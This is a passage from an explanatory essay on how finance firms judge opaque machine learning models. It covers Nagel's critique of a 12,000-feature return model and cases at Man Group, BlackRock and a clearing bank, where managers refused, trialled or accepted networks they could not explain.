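In the toy case, the forecast for a new month is the old month's return multiplied by how closely the two months' features match. The forecast is 2% if they match exactly and near zero if they are unrelated. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows that the full model works in much the same way. It averages the twelve past returns, weighting each by how similar that month's predictors were to today's.

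For these random features, the similarity of two months is roughly exp(−2*d*²), where *d* is the distance between their predictor values. It is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, 0.14 at 1 and 0.01 at 1.5. The weights also depend on how similar the twelve training months are to one another. Most of the predictors move slowly. The dividend ratio closest to this month's, for example, is probably last month's. The model therefore puts most weight on the latest returns, which makes it a momentum strategy that buys after the market has risen. When the predictors fluctuate more, every past month is less similar to the current one, and the model takes smaller positions.

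None of this depends on whether momentum has been profitable. The method can use only the past year because it is trained on twelve months of data. With decades of data, the current month could be matched to similar months in the distant past, and the forecast could average what happened next.

Nagel therefore wrote a rule simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. It gives last month's return a weight of 12/78, the month before that 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the weighted sum by the average variance of the 15 predictors. He compared it with the 12,000-feature model on real and altered data. The table gives information ratios, here the return that market exposure does not explain, divided by its volatility.

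| Data | 12,000 features | Spreadsheet rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real returns, real predictors | 0.255 | 0.388 |
| Real returns, scrambled predictors | 0.228 | 0.388 |
| Altered returns that tend to reverse | −0.193 | −0.432 |

Nagel scrambled the predictors by randomly flipping the sign of their unexpected monthly changes. This destroyed much of their information about future returns but preserved their slow movement and their volatility. The complex model performed almost as well as before. He then altered the returns so that rises tended to come before falls. A model that had learned from its training data would have stopped buying after rises, or at least stopped betting. The complex model kept buying after rises and lost money. The loss falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had learned momentum from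 the data.

The two accounts would lead a risk manager to different decisions. Kelly and his co-authors noticed that their model tended to cut its exposure ahead of recessions and concluded that it had learned to do so. Nagel's rule also does this, because it trades less when the predictors become volatile. A risk manager who believed the model could foresee recessions might buy less protection elsewhere. If Nagel is right, the model will cut its exposure only when its predictors become volatile, whether or not a recession follows.

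### Explaining a model by finding its simple twin

Nagel explained the model without interpreting any of its 12,000 coefficients. His spreadsheet rule somewhat resembles a surrogate model, but he derived its form from the mathematics of the method, then used it to predict how the complex model would behave on new data. A close match on past data would have been much weaker evidence, since two strategies can take similar positions for different reasons.

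The explanation is incomplete. When Nagel controls for the spreadsheet rule's returns, the complex model's extra return falls by about two thirds and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The remaining third could be luck or something the rule misses. His derivation also assumes that the first layer stays random, so a quant could not apply it directly to a network that trains every layer.

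A desk can run a simple rule alongside its neural network and credit the network only with the profit that the rule does not account for. If the rule accounts for all of the profit, the firm could trade the rule instead and would understand the reason for each trade.

### Replies and further objections

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) answer that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity and discuss how large models can learn from small samples.

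Some of the argument is about averaging. The original authors measured performance separately for many draws of the random features and averaged the results. Nagel recounts Jonathan Berk's objection that no investor could have earned those average Sharpe ratios. Daniel Buncic averaged the forecasts first and found that performance no longer improved with complexity. Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. Their reply is fair, as the 100 networks above illustrate, but it makes it harder to say what result would count against their claim.

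They also ran a placebo test, feeding the model artificial predictors that moved as slowly as the real ones. If the profits came only from slow-moving predictors, the artificial ones should have worked too, but they did not. Nagel points out that the artificial predictors had constant volatility, so the model could no longer vary its positions as volatility changed. His own scrambled predictors kept the changes in volatility, and the profits remained. His test is a better check of the mechanism he proposes, but he acknowledges that volatility may itself help to predict returns, and his scrambling could not remove that information.

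Guo and colleagues proposed an even simpler counterpart. They added a separate term for the average return to the model, refitted it, and found that its forecasts stayed close to the plain average of the last twelve months. The Sharpe ratios here are for their version with no explicit penalty.

| Period | 12,000 features | Twelve-month average | Holding the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
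| 1975–2020 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 1931–2020 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Since 1975, an investor would have done better, for the risk taken, by holding the market. When Guo and colleagues let the data choose the penalty each month, the penalty reached its highest permitted value almost half the time, which reduces the model to the average. The typical fit had about 2.5 effective degrees of freedom. They also replaced the predictors with blocks of data from randomly chosen other periods, and about two thirds of these versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the real one.

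Their theory explains why double descent can mislead. Forecast error can fall as a model grows even when the features carry no information. In an idealised case of this kind, the excess forecast error is σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1, where σ² is the variance of the unpredictable part of returns and γ is the number of features per observation. The excess equals σ² at γ = 2 and is about a thousandth of that at γ = 1,000, the ratio in the disputed model.

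Researchers have now proposed three simple rules that the model may be following. Nagel proposes momentum adjusted for volatility, Guo and colleagues favour the twelve-month average, and Kelly and Malamud argue that strategies based on the predictors' volatility are a closer match. The returns of these strategies overlap, so a good match with one does not rule out the others. The choice matters to a risk manager because each rule implies different conditions under which the model would lose money.

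The defenders have since moved to broader ground. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2026), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, ask how a firm should decide whether to license a $2 million dataset. If it tries a few models and they fail, it may wrongly conclude that the data are useless. Bryzgalova (2026), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, a discussion of their work, sets out the bound they derive:

true *R*² ≥ (*R*² on new data + *L*) / (1 + *L*).

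Here *R*² is the share of the variation in returns that the forecasts explain, and *L* measures how much the model's fitting method overfits. If a model's *R*² on new data is −1% and *L* is 5%, at least 3.8% of the variation is predictable in principle. That may justify more research on the dataset, but it doesn't justify trading the model, because a firm can't profit from a pattern its model hasn't learned.

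Nagel thinks large models for predicting returns may well learn real patterns from several decades of data on thousands of individual shares, and he notes that related models perform better with 360 months of data than with twelve. But the result from twelve months of market returns is poor evidence for using 12,000 features.

### Familiar inputs

Keeping a model simple also means choosing which inputs to leave out, and people may keep the inputs they know. Guecioueur (2023), in *Machine Traders, Human Behavior, and Model (Mis)Specification*, found this in a dozen contests on Quantiacs, a platform where participants write programs that trade futures. Participants had weeks to prepare, free machine learning software, and a shared set of prices and economic indicators. They could not add private data or override their programs once a contest began. The top entrants won a share of the profits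 on up to $1 million of investment.

Contestants given the same data and the same goal built very different programs. The median program had a negative Sharpe ratio on new data in many contests, while the top 10% of programs had ratios above 1.4 in ten of the twelve. The average correlation between two programs' daily trading volumes was below 0.4 in every contest.

The code was confidential, so Guecioueur studied the programs' trades to work out which economic indicators they responded to. The platform updated its indicators on different days, so if a program traded heavily when one of them changed, the program probably relied on it. Guecioueur scored each indicator's familiarity by how often it appeared in books and news articles, where exports and unemployment, for example, are common. A separate machine learning model estimated how well each indicator predicted returns.

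Programs by both newcomers and experienced participants traded more when familiar indicators changed, but only the experienced participants' programs also responded strongly to the indicators that predicted returns. When Quantiacs nearly doubled the number of available variables by adding economic data, newcomers did not benefit. Experienced participants with the new data beat similarly experienced ones without it by more than two points of Sharpe ratio. After one contest, participants typically used another 25 to 50 variables.

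Contest entrants may not resemble professional quants, who have colleagues to question their choices. Still, the finding complicates the case for keeping models simple. If a newcomer built a short formula from unemployment and exports, everyone could read it, but the newcomer might have chosen those inputs mainly because they were well known. A reviewer would see nothing odd in the formula, because the reviewer would know the same indicators.

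Before approving a short list of inputs, a reviewer can ask which variables the quant tried and dropped, and how the model performs on new data when some of them are added back. A risk manager who can't see a model's code can use Guecioueur's method of recording how much the model trades when each input changes and comparing that with what its builder believes it responds to.

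## A trading model refused and an alarm model accepted

A quant at a large UK hedge fund told Hansen and Borch about a model that had done well in ten years of backtests. Senior management refused to trade it because nobody on the team could say where its predictions came from. "It was the best we had ever done," the quant said. In the same study, the risk team at a European clearing bank adopted a neural network, even though such networks are also hard to explain. It flags clients whose trading has suddenly changed, so that a risk manager can call them and ask why.

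### Critical model uncertainty

Between late 2017 and late 2020, the study's research team interviewed 182 people at hedge funds, trading firms, brokers, banks, exchanges, data vendors and regulators. Hansen and Borch focus on 45 of them who used machine learning in investment, trading or risk management. They also draw on visits to trading firms and on industry reports and blogs. Because they promised the interviewees anonymity, outsiders cannot check the account of any one model. The interviews also do not show how often managers refuse a model.

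The term critical model uncertainty builds on a distinction by the French sociologist Laurent Thévenot. Natural uncertainty is about what other people will do, such as how much of a product buyers will want, and market prices help reduce it. Critical uncertainty is harder to remove because people cannot settle what kind of action they are looking at. Thévenot's example is blood donation, which is neither quite a market transaction nor simply an act of sympathy. Hansen and Borch argue that a neural network can reduce uncertainty about the market while leaving its users with no workable account of how it did so.

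They also use the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon's idea that when staff condense evidence into a conclusion and pass on only the conclusion, the recipients have to trust them. A manager can ask an analyst to show the working behind a forecast, but even the quant who built a neural network cannot show the working behind its output. Senior management at the UK fund would have had to trust people who were themselves relying on test results.

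The quant who regretted the refusal had helped build the model, and the managers may have had other doubts. In the quoted account, the quant does not mention how many models the team tried first or whether it reserved any of the ten years for an out-of-sample test, so the backtest may be weaker evidence than it sounds.

Another quant, at an American hedge fund, had once priced exotic products so complicated that it was hard to tell how risky they were in a given market. The quant said that anyone who isn't comfortable with what a model does under stress takes a big risk by trading it, and that traders and portfolio managers "would never put money on something they do not understand". A former developer at a Chicago high-frequency firm had seen the firm hire people to recreate machine learning strategies that had made money elsewhere. The recreated strategies seldom worked, and he compared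 the results to a coin toss.

Twelve of the 45 interviewees brought up overfitting, which Hansen and Borch think is harder to detect in an opaque model. They are only partly right, because an out-of-sample test works for any model. But when there is too little new data for a conclusive test, someone who can read a model's formula can at least judge whether the pattern it uses makes sense.

### Man Group waited two years

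Hansen and Borch say that two large firms, Man Group and BlackRock, shelved models that were too opaque to explain. For Man Group, a London hedge fund company, they cite Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017), but that article describes the company delaying its model rather than rejecting it.

Around 2012, engineers at AHL, Man Group's computer-driven trading unit, had a system that made good returns in simulations, but they could not explain its trades. Man usually moved its most promising ideas from testing to real money within weeks. Luke Ellis, then on the executive committee and later chief executive, did not think clients who had lost money would accept "I can't tell you why" as an answer. The firm kept the system in testing until 2014, when the portfolio manager Nick Granger let it trade a small amount of money from a portfolio he ran. It made a profit, so he kept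 increasing the amount.

By 2015 artificial intelligence was producing about half the profits of AHL Dimension, one of Man's biggest funds, while controlling only a small part of its assets. Engineers had capped the system's exposure and set rules on volatility and trading costs. A person examined unusual trades before the system could execute them, and engineers used an "autopsy tool" to study its decisions afterwards. Man also chose where the money came from based on how well tested each technique was. In 2016 it had clients' money in machine learning but only seed capital in deep learning, according to *Man AHL investors profit from artificial intelligence* (2016), a report by the trade publication Risk.net.

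The outcome is encouraging, but journalists had less reason to write about a trial that failed. AHL Dimension gained almost 15% in the three years to June 2017, which was nearly double the industry average but less than 5% a year.

### BlackRock dropped two forecasts

*BlackRock shelves unexplainable AI liquidity models* (Risk.net, 2018) reports that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, shelved two neural networks. One forecast market volume, and the other forecast redemption risk, the risk that investors will withdraw their money from a fund. Both were models of liquidity, or how easily a fund can sell what it holds, rather than trading models. They beat other models in tests, but the quants could not explain the output to senior management. "The senior people want to see something they can understand," said Stefano Pasquali, BlackRock's head of liquidity research.

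Pasquali had earlier called liquidity a typical use for neural networks because many features affect it in non-linear ways, Risk.net reported in *BlackRock to use machine learning to gauge liquidity risk*. He also co-wrote BlackRock's paper on the technology, Novick, Fox and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in asset management* (2019), which suggested best practices for asset managers and regulators. By 2023 he was saying that the technological tipping point had come a few years before and that the task now was to scale up, according to The DESK's *FILS US 2023* (2023). It is unclear whether BlackRock ever revived the two networks it had shelved.

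### Large quantitative funds in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, Man Group's chief technology officer, Gary Collier, said on the Odd Lots podcast that all the firm's trading decisions were "ultimately explainable". He contrasted Man, which typically holds positions for days to months, with high-frequency traders, whose huge networks produce output he called "completely inscrutable". The interview appears in The Transcript Desk's *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth in Token Spending*.

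Collier's claim is hard to reconcile with Ellis's 2017 remark to Bloomberg that if you know exactly what a system is doing and why, "it's not machine learning". They may have had different standards in mind. In August 2015 Man's system profited from a sell-off, then bought after US markets had fallen about 3%. Granger said it bought because it had found similar sell-offs in the past. A client might accept that answer, but it would not help anyone predict the next purchase.

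Man Numeric, the group's Boston unit, now uses a system called AlphaGPT, in which language models propose trading signals, write the code and run the backtests. Portfolio manager Ziang Fang said in AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT* that the system has to state a hypothesis and an economic reason before the backtest and cannot change them afterwards. Developers read the code line by line, and an investment committee decides whether to trade the signal. Collier said 15 or 20 models had been approved. A year earlier, Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* had reported several dozen approved signals, so the two figures may count different things. People can read this code, which is a large advantage over a network's weights.

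AQR Capital Management, another large quantitative firm, has by contrast moved towards machine learning. Its co-founder Cliff Asness once had reservations about the technique, especially with limited data. By April 2025 it was behind about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR's flagship multi-strategy fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025). The firm has also said that not all signals need support from economic theory, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in Climateer Investing's *AQR's "Hard to Believe" Study Spurs Clash* (2025). Bryan Kelly is AQR's head of machine learning, so his defence of models with 12,000 coefficients has some commercial value to the firm.

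A firm can know its trading rule without having an economic theory to explain it, as ATD did when it copied the day traders, but at the UK fund nobody could tell the managers what rule the model followed.

### The argument for refusing

Hansen and Borch do not set out the managers' case as a formal argument, but their interviews suggest this one.

1. Without an explanation of how a model reaches its predictions, a firm cannot foresee when it will fail.
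2. If the firm cannot foresee that, it cannot size the risk.
3. A firm should not trade a risk it cannot size.
4. So it should not trade the model.

An explanation can help a firm foresee failure. An anonymous algorithmic trader interviewed in Logic's *Money Machines* (2019) gives the example of buying shares that rose last month. If enough people do this, they push the price too high and the shares may well fall. A trader who has thought about the mechanism knows to watch for crowding. A quant can feed a neural network invented market conditions and see what it predicts, but cannot test them all. Even if each of 100 inputs could only be low, normal or high, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations.

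However, people also fail to foresee losses in strategies they understand very well. In late 2019 Asness said it was time to put more weight on cheap shares, one of the oldest ideas in investing. The strategy slumped again during the pandemic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AQR's Cliff Asness Says AI Has Now Taken Over Parts of His Job* (2024). Earlier in 2019 he told an audience that quantitative investing "feels like black box when losing" (ThinkAdvisor, *AQR's Asness*, 2019). Conversely, Nagel's work on the 12,000-coefficient model suggests that people can sometimes foresee the losses of a model they cannot read.

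Patterns with no known cause are safer to use where conditions stay the same. A columnist in Jewish World Review recalls trying to predict roulette in the 1970s. One group used equations from physics, while his group searched a large amount of rough data for patterns, hoping to catch flaws such as a tilted wheel or a soft slot. Traders who notice a market pattern can erase it, unlike gamblers who notice a tilted wheel, so the roulette example gives only limited support to trading on unexplained patterns.

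### Sizing a risk without explaining it

A firm can often limit a loss without knowing what would cause it. If a $1 billion fund gives a model $5 million to buy shares, with no borrowing, the model cannot lose more than $5 million, or 0.5% of the fund, whatever the network computes. The limit is less secure if the model can sell short, because a $5 million short position loses $5 million if the price doubles and more if it keeps rising.

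A cap on losses also doesn't cover other kinds of damage. In early 2024, trading models at Lingjun, a Chinese fund manager, sent a concentrated batch of sell orders that led to exchange penalties and a crisis at the firm. Lingjun responded with stricter risk parameters and real-time monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *China quant funds draw billions as AI trounces human traders*. The newspaper credits these changes for Lingjun's average return of more than 70% in 2025. But Lingjun had also added new trading signals, and 2025 was a very good year for Chinese quant funds, so the return is weak evidence that the controls helped.

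Starting small, as Man did, lets a firm gather evidence while keeping any losses affordable, but the evidence accumulates slowly. The table assumes a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and a one-in-ten chance each year of a serious failure. The middle column shows how many standard errors above zero the strategy's average return would typically be.

| Length of record | Standard errors above zero | Chance that the record contains no failure |
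|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 90% |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 81% |
| 10 years | 3.2 | 35% |
| 20 years | 4.5 | 12% |

A two-year trial would usually miss the failure. A ten-year record would be good evidence that the strategy had been profitable, provided the team hadn't picked it from a long list, but about a third of such records would still contain no failure. The managers at the UK fund therefore had some reason to want more than a backtest. A longer record would also have helped, but few quants can wait ten years for one.

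Diversification reduces the damage any one model can do. Anthony Ledford, AHL's chief scientist, stressed diversity and was wary of putting too much faith in any one prediction model, according to IBTimes UK's *Hedge fund firm Man AHL cuts through the noise around machine learning*. If a fund divides its money equally among 20 models, each with a volatility of 10%, the fund's volatility is 2.2% when the models' returns are uncorrelated and 7.2% when every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Man's researchers programmed in penalties for strategies that too closely resembled existing ones. The penalties help with similarities the researchers can measure, but models that nobody can read may still share a weakness that has not yet shown up in their returns.

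With these methods, a firm can often decide how large a loss to accept, even though it may not know how likely that loss is. This weakens the claim that a firm cannot size a risk it does not understand. According to *AQR's Problem With Machine Learning*, AQR once suggested a similar approach for strategies with little history, writing that even very strong signals might prudently get only small weights in a portfolio.

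### Human traders and their clients

Firms already give money to people whose judgement they cannot fully inspect. Collier told the podcast that Man's discretionary managers, who pick investments themselves, are open about roughly 90% of their process. They keep the rest secret because they think it is where their value lies, and they might be able to explain it if they had to. But the trader in Logic says that everyone in finance looks for a story about why they do what they do, and that many of those stories are not robust. A trader may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the decision.

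Managers have good reasons to treat a network differently from a trader, although rejecting it solely because its reasoning is hidden would be inconsistent. They have long experience of how traders go wrong, from overconfidence to hiding losses. They can ask a trader about a situation that has never happened before, and the answer may expose a gap in the trader's thinking. A trader also makes mistakes more slowly than a network can. At most, the comparison supports giving a network the small amount of money and strict limit that a sensible firm gives a new trader.

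Clients are a better reason to refuse. Ellis worried about what he would say to them after a loss, and a good limit would not give him an explanation. *Smart Beta's Big Challenge* reports Asness's argument that clear understanding makes a strategy easier to stick with "even if it doesn't make it a better strategy". If clients withdraw during a bad year, they miss any recovery and the firm loses their fees. A proprietary trading firm has no clients to reassure, which may help explain why the Dutch firms AFM studied put performance ahead of explainability.

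A wrong explanation can also reassure a client, which is a drawback of this commercial reason. The trader in Logic points out that hedge funds earn fees on the money they manage even when they perform badly, so a fund with a persuasive explanation can keep collecting fees for years.

The argument supports a small trial with firm limits more strongly than an outright refusal. Refusing is sensible if the likely profit would not cover the cost of monitoring the model, if its losses are hard to cap, or if clients would leave. It is not known whether the managers at the UK fund considered a trial.

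### The clearing bank's alarm

A bank with a clearing division is exposed to the mistakes of other firms' algorithms. The bank that Hansen and Borch studied settles derivatives trades and lends clients money to finance their positions. In return, clients post collateral, and the bank checks daily that it is sufficient. The bank's risk team uses a measure related to Value-at-Risk, a standard estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a given period with a given probability. Such measures assume fairly normal markets, and the team did not expect them to detect when a client's trading program had gone wrong.

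Around 2014, the head of the risk team noticed that the bank had begun storing large amounts of transaction data. Clients made about four million transactions a day on the local exchange and eight to ten million worldwide. He thought the data might reveal malfunctioning algorithms, but he knew little about the techniques for finding them, so the bank hired a machine learning specialist.

They chose an unsupervised neural network, so nobody had to label past transactions as normal or faulty. This suits the problem because there are few known malfunctions to learn from. Hansen and Borch do not specify the design, but a common one is the autoencoder, which compresses a description of a client's trading into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. It learns to rebuild common patterns accurately but may rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error serves as an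 alarm score. Suppose a client usually makes about 60 trades a minute. The network might rebuild 60 as 58, an error of 2. If the client suddenly makes 10,000 trades in a minute and the network rebuilds that as 300, the error is 9,700 and the bank gets an alert.

The head of the team gave the similar example of a client that normally trades once a second or once every fifteen minutes and suddenly makes ten thousand transactions in one second. He would call the client and ask whether something was wrong or its trading strategy had changed. The client might confirm a new strategy or discover a fault. If it could do neither, the bank would have good reason to look more closely at its positions.

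A simple cap on trades per second would also catch that example. The network is worth the trouble only if it finds subtler changes, such as an unusual combination of products, sizes and times of day. Hansen and Borch do not report how many faults it found or how many false alarms it raised. They base their account on interviews with the two people most involved in creating the network.

Even a low rate of false alarms would matter at this scale. If the network wrongly flagged one transaction in a thousand, eight million transactions a day would produce 8,000 false alarms. If it instead scored 200 clients once an hour for eight hours, the same error rate would produce fewer than two a day, which a small team could follow up.

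### What a telephone call can check

The risk manager can check an alert by calling the client, without understanding the network. The client knows things the bank does not, and once the client has answered, the bank can act on that answer and ignore the alarm score. If the alarm was false, the call takes a few minutes and may annoy the client slightly.

Calling the client takes time, and ATD's faulty program lost $3 million in under a minute. A client in trouble may also want to reassure its bank. If the client uses a second-generation system that retrains itself, its trading could change without anyone there deciding to change it. The bank also won't call if the network misses a fault. To find out how often the network misses faults, the bank would have to add artificial ones to past data and count how many the network catches, regardless of what formal validation its supervisors require.

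If a model predicts that a share will rise two cents, the firm cannot call anyone to confirm it, because other traders can offer opinions but none of them knows the answer. The firm can record forecasts without trading on them and compare them with later prices. This costs little and is worth doing, but it will not show how other traders respond to real orders, as ATD learned from the better-informed brokers on Instinet. Judging a model that is right 52% of the time also takes many forecasts.

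Some trading models are easier to check. According to *Quant hedge fund of the year*, a Risk.net profile of AHL, the unit used machine learning to choose the route for each order, and the algorithm sent more trades by the routes that achieved better execution. The firm could measure the result soon after each trade, and its human traders competed with the other routes.

Good measurements were apparently not enough to keep a deep neural network in use at JP Morgan. The bank introduced the network in 2019 to place currency orders with as little effect on the price as possible. WatersTechnology's *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that the bank later phased the network out in favour of simpler models that it could explain more easily to clients. BlackRock's managers also turned down their volume-forecasting network, even though its forecasts would have been easy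 to check against the true volume at the end of each day.

Ease of checking therefore cannot fully explain why the clearing bank accepted its network. The network also had a smaller role than BlackRock's model. The bank's existing risk model still set the collateral, and an alert only gave a risk manager a reason to make a phone call. BlackRock had planned to use machine learning to estimate what it would cost to sell a fund's holdings if investors withdrew their money. A wrong estimate could have left a fund short of cash, and its managers would have had to defend a number they could not explain.

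## A trading firm that tried to explain its own neural network

BlackRock and JP Morgan gave up neural networks they could not easily explain to managers or clients. The trading firm in Borch and Min's *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* (2022) based its automated trading on a deep neural network and tried to explain the network's predictions. Borch and Min call these predictions "actionable", meaning the firm could trade on them, so a mistaken explanation could lead the firm to keep a bad strategy or stop a good one.

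According to the paper's abstract, the staff's efforts combined anthropomorphic thinking, in which people described the machine in human terms, with technomorphic thinking, in which they adapted their own thinking to the machine. Drawing on the idea of companionship between species, Borch and Min call this relationship human–machine companionship. They also call for more research on how experts and users try to explain machine learning in practice.

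Both belonged to AlgoFinance, a research project whose team included social scientists and three researchers from the hard sciences, according to the journal blog Big Data & Society (2020). Copenhagen Business School's *CBS researcher awarded prominent grant* describes the project's plans for interviews and fieldwork inside trading firms, followed by work on how fully automated algorithms interact. Tung's *Comprehending machine learning explainability*, a literature review for the data company Neudata, covers what appears to be the same paper and calls it a longitudinal study of a high-frequency trading firm.

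A study of one firm can show that people explain a network in this way, but not how common the practice is. A firm that lets sociologists watch may also be unusually interested in explanation. The abstract names no tools and gives no figures on how often the staff's explanations were right, so it offers evidence of how people reason but little evidence of whether they succeed. *The end of theory?* (Svetlova and Arnoldi, 2026) cites a 2024 Bank of England survey that covered many financial firms but relied on their own assessments. In it, 34% claimed a "complete understanding" of the AI they used and 46% a partial one.

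### Human terms and machine terms

An invented example shows how the two ways of thinking might work on a trading desk. Suppose the network forecasts that the share in the order book table will fall by 1.5 cents, and the system sells. In the seconds before, stock index futures fell and other traders cancelled many of their bids. A trader says the network panicked when the bids disappeared.

A quant can test this anthropomorphic explanation by changing some of the recorded inputs and running the network again.

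| Change to the recorded inputs | Forecast price change, in cents |
|---|---|
| None | −1.5 |
| Cancellations at their usual level | −1.4 |
| No fall in futures | −0.2 |
| Both changes | 0.0 |

The cancellations hardly mattered. The trader was wrong about the cause but had given the quant a definite claim to check. The quant should still be careful with the altered inputs, because some combinations may never occur in the market. The network would not have been trained on those, so its output for them would be unreliable.

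The word "panicked" is also misleading about what the network will do next. Until the firm retrains it, the network will give the same forecast whenever it gets the same inputs, whether a minute or a year later. The trader might instead wait for it to calm down, as people who panic usually do.

To think technomorphically, the trader would describe the market in terms of the network's inputs. Suppose a central bank makes a surprise announcement and the network, which has no news feed, forecasts a fall. Its inputs show only that the spread has widened from one cent to four and that futures have dropped. A trader who says the network "reacted to the announcement" overlooks that a faulty data feed with the same numbers would have produced the same forecast. A trader who thinks in terms of the inputs will know to check the feed.

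This habit has a drawback, since someone who thinks only in terms of the network's inputs may stop looking for what they leave out. Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees complained that AI models learn mainly from past data and cannot anticipate, for example, the departure of an executive important to a company's success. A financial consultant told them that many such factors emerge only in conversation with the client. To know which inputs the network lacks, a trader needs to retain some knowledge of the market that the network doesn't have.

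### Familiarity with a companion

The phrase "companion species" is best known from the theorist Donna Haraway's writing about people and dogs. A dog's owner learns to read its posture and barking and can often predict what it will do without knowing what it experiences. The owner changes too, perhaps by using short commands and keeping regular hours. Staff who work with a network every day could come to know it in a similar way.

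*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues that explainability develops through the interaction between the information a system provides and how people interpret and use it, which a purely technical account of explanation would miss. An experienced quant might learn a great deal from a list of input weights that means nothing to a portfolio manager. Esposito (2022), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, also asks whether people must be able to see inside a system to have an explanation of it. Dog owners, for example, can evidently make sense of their dogs' behaviour without knowing how the dogs' brains produce it.

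But they may only be familiar with the network, which is enough to predict its behaviour in circumstances like those they have met before. Someone who understands a system can also say what would change its behaviour, including in new circumstances. A firm could test for the difference by showing its staff the inputs from 100 ordinary moments in the market and asking whether the network forecast a rise or a fall, then repeating the exercise with 100 unusual combinations of inputs. Suppose they get 85 right in the ordinary cases and 55 in the unusual ones. Guessing would give 50 on average, with a standard error of 5, so the second score could easily be luck. These staff would know little more than how the network usually behaves. If the test had been on ATD's first pricing equation instead, anyone with the equation and a calculator could have got every answer right in both rounds.

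Borch (2022), in *Machine learning, knowledge risk, and principal-agent problems in automated trading*, concludes from 213 interviews that some machine learning systems change the risks that come from missing knowledge, particularly when market settings change dramatically. The firm most needs help after such a change, but its staff would then be least familiar with the network because they would have little experience of it in that kind of market.

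Even in calm markets, a model can drift: its performance changes as new data depart from the old. Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees watched for drift with statistical tests, including the population stability index, which compares how often an input (in this example, the spread) falls into each of several bands in the old and new data.

| Spread | Share of training data | Share of last week's data |
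|---|---|---|
| One cent | 60% | 40% |
| Two cents | 30% | 35% |
| Three cents or more | 10% | 25% |

The index multiplies each band's change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old one, then adds up the results. Here the total is 0.23. It would be zero if nothing had changed, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a serious shift. Someone has to decide what to do about 0.23, because the index measures only the change in the inputs, and a network may perform well or very badly with a wider spread.

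The people Svetlova and Arnoldi interviewed filled this gap partly with "experience" and "domain knowledge". One said that drift can happen very quickly and that it is often hard to step in early enough. Such experience is valuable, but it is a stronger reason to cut positions than to increase them. If an employee says the network is behaving oddly, the firm should treat the remark as a reason to cut positions and investigate, much as Tom used the screams from neighbouring desks.

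The comparison with animals fails in other ways too. Dogs have fears and wants, so an owner who says that a dog is frightened may well be right. A dog also changes slowly, while a network retrained overnight may respond differently in the morning, and the staff would then be familiar with a network that no longer exists. And a dog adapts to its owner, but a network's weights adapt to market data, and the staff affect them only through decisions such as what data to use and when to retrain. Companionship fairly describes the staff's side of the relationship, but the comparison is too weak to show that they understand the network.

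### Factors without a direction

In Svetlova and Arnoldi's 22 interviews and informal conversations, which covered investment, banking, credit services and financial analysis, several people said they had dealt with explainability by using software that identifies the factors behind a prediction. Svetlova and Arnoldi think these tools do not explain causes.

Their best example comes from lending, where one interviewee described models that gave "length of employment" as a reason for refusing a loan. Applicants had to guess whether they had been in the job for too short a time, and might lose it, or for too long, and had poor prospects of a raise.

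Adding a plus or minus sign would only partly help. If an attribution assigns minus ten points to three years in a job, the applicant learns that three years lowered the score relative to some reference point, but not whether two years or ten would have been better. The same problem arises in the earlier trading example, where an attribution assigned 0.9 cents of a forecast rise to the order book because bids outnumbered offers. A trader might infer that even more bids would raise the forecast. The quant can check by varying only that input, and might get the following results.

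| Shares bid for each share offered | Forecast price change, in cents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.4 |
| 12 | −0.6 |

The forecast rises and then falls as the imbalance grows, so the trader's inference would have been wrong for very large imbalances. The curve shows the desk the direction of the effect at each point, at least while the other inputs don't change. The interviewee's complaint therefore applies more to the explanations that lenders give applicants than to what a firm could find out.

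The curve still does not show why an order book crowded with bids would precede a fall in price. Perhaps traders who want to sell sometimes post large bids that they intend to cancel, to make demand look strong. If so, very lopsided books should have unusually many cancelled bids, which the quant can check. The quant got the question from the network's output, but needed a hypothesis about other traders' motives to know what evidence to look for.

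This is close to Svetlova and Arnoldi's main point, that people need theory to judge whether a causal link is valid and where it will stop holding. They call AI-driven finance "theory-agnostic". Their argument covers both the causes of a forecast and the causes of market moves. Because the firm owns the network, a quant can often find what causes a forecast by changing inputs and rerunning the network as often as needed, but nobody can rerun the market to find what moves it.

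### Networks that react to one another

An explanation of one firm's network covers only part of what happens in a market where other firms' programs respond to its orders. *Trading Beyond Understanding* (Borch, 2026) includes a chapter titled "Explaining Automatons' Action and Interaction". Borch draws on more than a decade of fieldwork, with over 200 interviews, and uses "trading automatons" for semi-independent systems that learn from markets and act on their own. The publisher's page carries praise from MacKenzie, who knows of no directly competing work, and from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who recommends the book's questions about agency to theorists. Because the publisher chose these endorsements, they are better evidence of the fieldwork's standing than of whether critics accept the argument.

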